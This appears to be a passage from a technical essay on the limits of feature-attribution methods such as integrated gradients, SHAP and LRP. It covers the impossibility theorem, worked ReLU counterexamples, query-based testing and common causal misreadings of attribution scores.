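A user might hope to infer from the scores alone how the network's output would change if the input changed, without running the network again. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a hypothesis test. The user sees the scores for one input and must choose between two hypotheses about how the output changes as one feature varies within a distance δ of its actual value. For example, the null hypothesis may be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls.

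The user's test converts the scores into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Its specificity is the lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis among all models for which that hypothesis is true. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting the null hypothesis among all models for which the alternative is true. Deciding by coin toss, without the scores, gives a specificity and sensitivity that sum to 1, even if the coin is biased.

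The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the feature scores sum to the output minus its average over the baseline distribution.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function and its own baseline.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also requires the baseline to have some weight outside the neighbourhood being studied, and the class of models to include functions that bend there, which moderately large ReLU networks can represent. Under these conditions, specificity and sensitivity sum to at most 1, so no test based on the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

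Two single-feature models show why. The example uses the input x = 2, a baseline of 0 and the neighbourhood from 1.5 to 2.5.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | ReLU(x) | (5/3)ReLU(x) − (8/3)ReLU(x − 1.5) |
| Output at the baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Output at x = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Slope near x = 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Score from any complete method | 2 | 2 |

Both models have a score of 2, but raising x raises the output of A and lowers that of B. Suppose a test has probability p of rejecting the hypothesis that raising x raises the output when the score is 2. Its specificity is at most 1 − p because the hypothesis is true for A, and its sensitivity is at most p because the hypothesis is false for B.

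The general proof works in the same way. For a model that is a sum of functions fⱼ, completeness and linearity force the score of feature j to be fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ over the baseline. This formula does not include the slope at the input. Changing fⱼ farther from the input can change the average and produce any desired score, whatever fⱼ does near the input.

This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ask how often scores are misleading on average. For models axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, they conclude that the score has the wrong sign for 25% to 50% of models. Their proof requires a baseline with an average of zero, but their proposition does not state this condition. A baseline of 0.9 with n = 2 satisfies the stated conditions, yet the sign is wrong for less than 1% of models.

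In their experiments, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They then tested whether the scores from several attribution methods, not including LRP, showed which direction would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

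### Which LRP rules meet the premises

Linearity is easy to test on y = x₁ − x₂. The score of x₁ must stay the same when only x₂ changes.

| Rule | Score of x₁ at (3, 1) | Score of x₁ at (3, 2) | Linear? | Complete for a zero baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | yes, in ReLU networks | without biases |
| ε = 1 | 2 | 1.5 | no | no |
| γ = 1 | 2.4 | 1.5 | no | without biases |
| z⁺ | 2 | 1 | no | without biases, if the output has a positive contribution |
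| α = 2, β = 1, normalised | 4 | 2 | no | without biases |

The entries for rule 0 exclude inputs exactly on a switching point. The z⁺ rule can also be complete when hidden units have negative biases, as in model B, because it gives those biases no relevance, but no rule in the table satisfies both premises for ReLU networks in general. Conservation does not guarantee completeness, because the sum over features leaves out any relevance that goes to biases.

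Rule 0 satisfies both premises in ReLU networks without biases, but the theorem does not apply to this class of models because it is too simple. For positive values of a single feature, such a network can compute only a straight line through zero. The score then determines the slope, so models like A and B cannot have the same score.

Sarpong and Commey mark LRP as complete, linear and continuous without separating its rules. The table contradicts the claim of linearity, and rule 0 is not continuous, because its scores can jump when a gate switches. Integrated gradients satisfies both requirements of the impossibility theorem, which limits what users can infer from the method's scores. Sarpong and Commey therefore misstate the theorem when they summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

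An LRP rule can be unreliable even if the theorem does not cover it. The z⁺ rule gives x a score of 2 in both A and B, so it cannot distinguish rising from falling either. Rule 0 does distinguish them, giving 2 in A and −2 in B. But at (2, 1), it gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 2 in both the two-unit network and 2 · ReLU(x₂). Removing x₁ changes the output of the first but not the second, so these scores alone cannot show whether removing x₁ has an effect.

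Bilodeau and colleagues claim that the plain gradient can perfectly distinguish flat from changing behaviour in a small enough neighbourhood. Their proposition uses one neighbourhood size for all models, but they prove only that each model has a suitable size of its own. A model can be flat at the input and bend just beyond it. The gradient therefore needs a stated range, which the calculation for rule 0 provides.

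### Defining the task and testing it

The way around the theorem is to state exactly what one wants to know and then query the model. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test for whether changing a feature ever changes the output. It tries n random values in a range of length δ and reports an effect if any of them changes the output, so it never reports an effect that does not exist. If the slope never exceeds L and the change reaches at least ε somewhere, they give the probability of detecting it as

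1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

The reasoning is that the output must differ from its original value for a distance of ε/L on both sides of the point where the change reaches ε. But if this point is at the end of the range, only one side lies within the range.

The formula fails for the two-unit network. As x₁ falls from 2 to 0, the slope never exceeds 1 and the change reaches 1 at x₁ = 0, so by the formula a single query is certain to detect the change. But queries between 1 and 2 detect no change, so a single query succeeds only half the time. Replacing 2ε with ε makes the formula safe, and it then gives ten queries about a 99.9% chance of detecting the change.

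The correction matters more when features change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 evaluations can detect a 1% change in output with over 90% probability, if each feature can vary by 5% and L is 1. In the worst case, the correction multiplies this by 2¹⁰, to over 20 million. They also prove that for any test that only queries the model, the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features in the worst case. Interval bounds also use the model's weights, so a single calculation can sometimes settle the question.

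### Causal misreadings

Sarpong and Commey warn that confusing attributions with causal effects is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. They want researchers to report the choices that determine what a score means: how the method represents an absent feature, the baseline, the path from it to the input, the distribution of perturbations, and the conservation rule.

Researchers have misread attributions in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' risk of death.

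| Misreading | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| A zero score means no effect. | Rule 0 gives x₁ zero at (2, 1), but removing x₁ lowers the output by 1. |
| A small score means that removal would matter little. | For 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ at x = 1, gradient times input is 0.03, but setting x to 0 lowers the output by 0.99. |
| A positive score means that raising the feature raises the output. | Integrated gradients gives x a score of 2 in model B, where raising x lowers the output. |
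| A non-zero score means that the network depends on the feature. | In ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂) at (1, 1), z⁺ gives half the relevance to x₂. |
| If two methods disagree, at least one is wrong. | For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the scores (½, ½) and (0, 1) are both correct for their own baselines. |
| A heatmap on the right object shows that the network used the object. | A heatmap can match a human annotation while the network relies on something outside it. |

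Even Sarpong and Commey describe the interventional Shapley value as how much the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to its baseline. That change is the unit-level effect, which was twice the Shapley value in the beach network.

### What one can say about one prediction

For the two-unit network at (2, 1), each kind of evidence supports a different statement:

| Evidence | Statement |
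|---|---|
| z⁺ scores | "The z⁺ rule assigns 4/3 of the output to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂." |
| Rule-0 scores alone | "With both gates held on, removing x₁ would leave the output at 2, and removing x₂ would lower it to 0." |
| Rule-0 scores and a certified range | "Setting x₁ to any value from 1 to 2, with x₂ at 1, leaves the output at 2." |
| One further run, with x₁ = 0 | "Setting x₁ to 0, with x₂ at 1, lowers the output from 2 to 1." |
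| Runs for all four combinations | "Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 1, setting x₂ to 0 lowers it by 2, and setting both to 0 lowers it by 2." |
| The same runs and a correct feature SCM with x₂ = x₁/2 | "Changing the real feature x₁ to 0 would lower the prediction from 2 to 0." |
| All of this, and evidence that the outcome responds as the prediction does | "Changing the real feature x₁ to 0 would lower the outcome by 2." |
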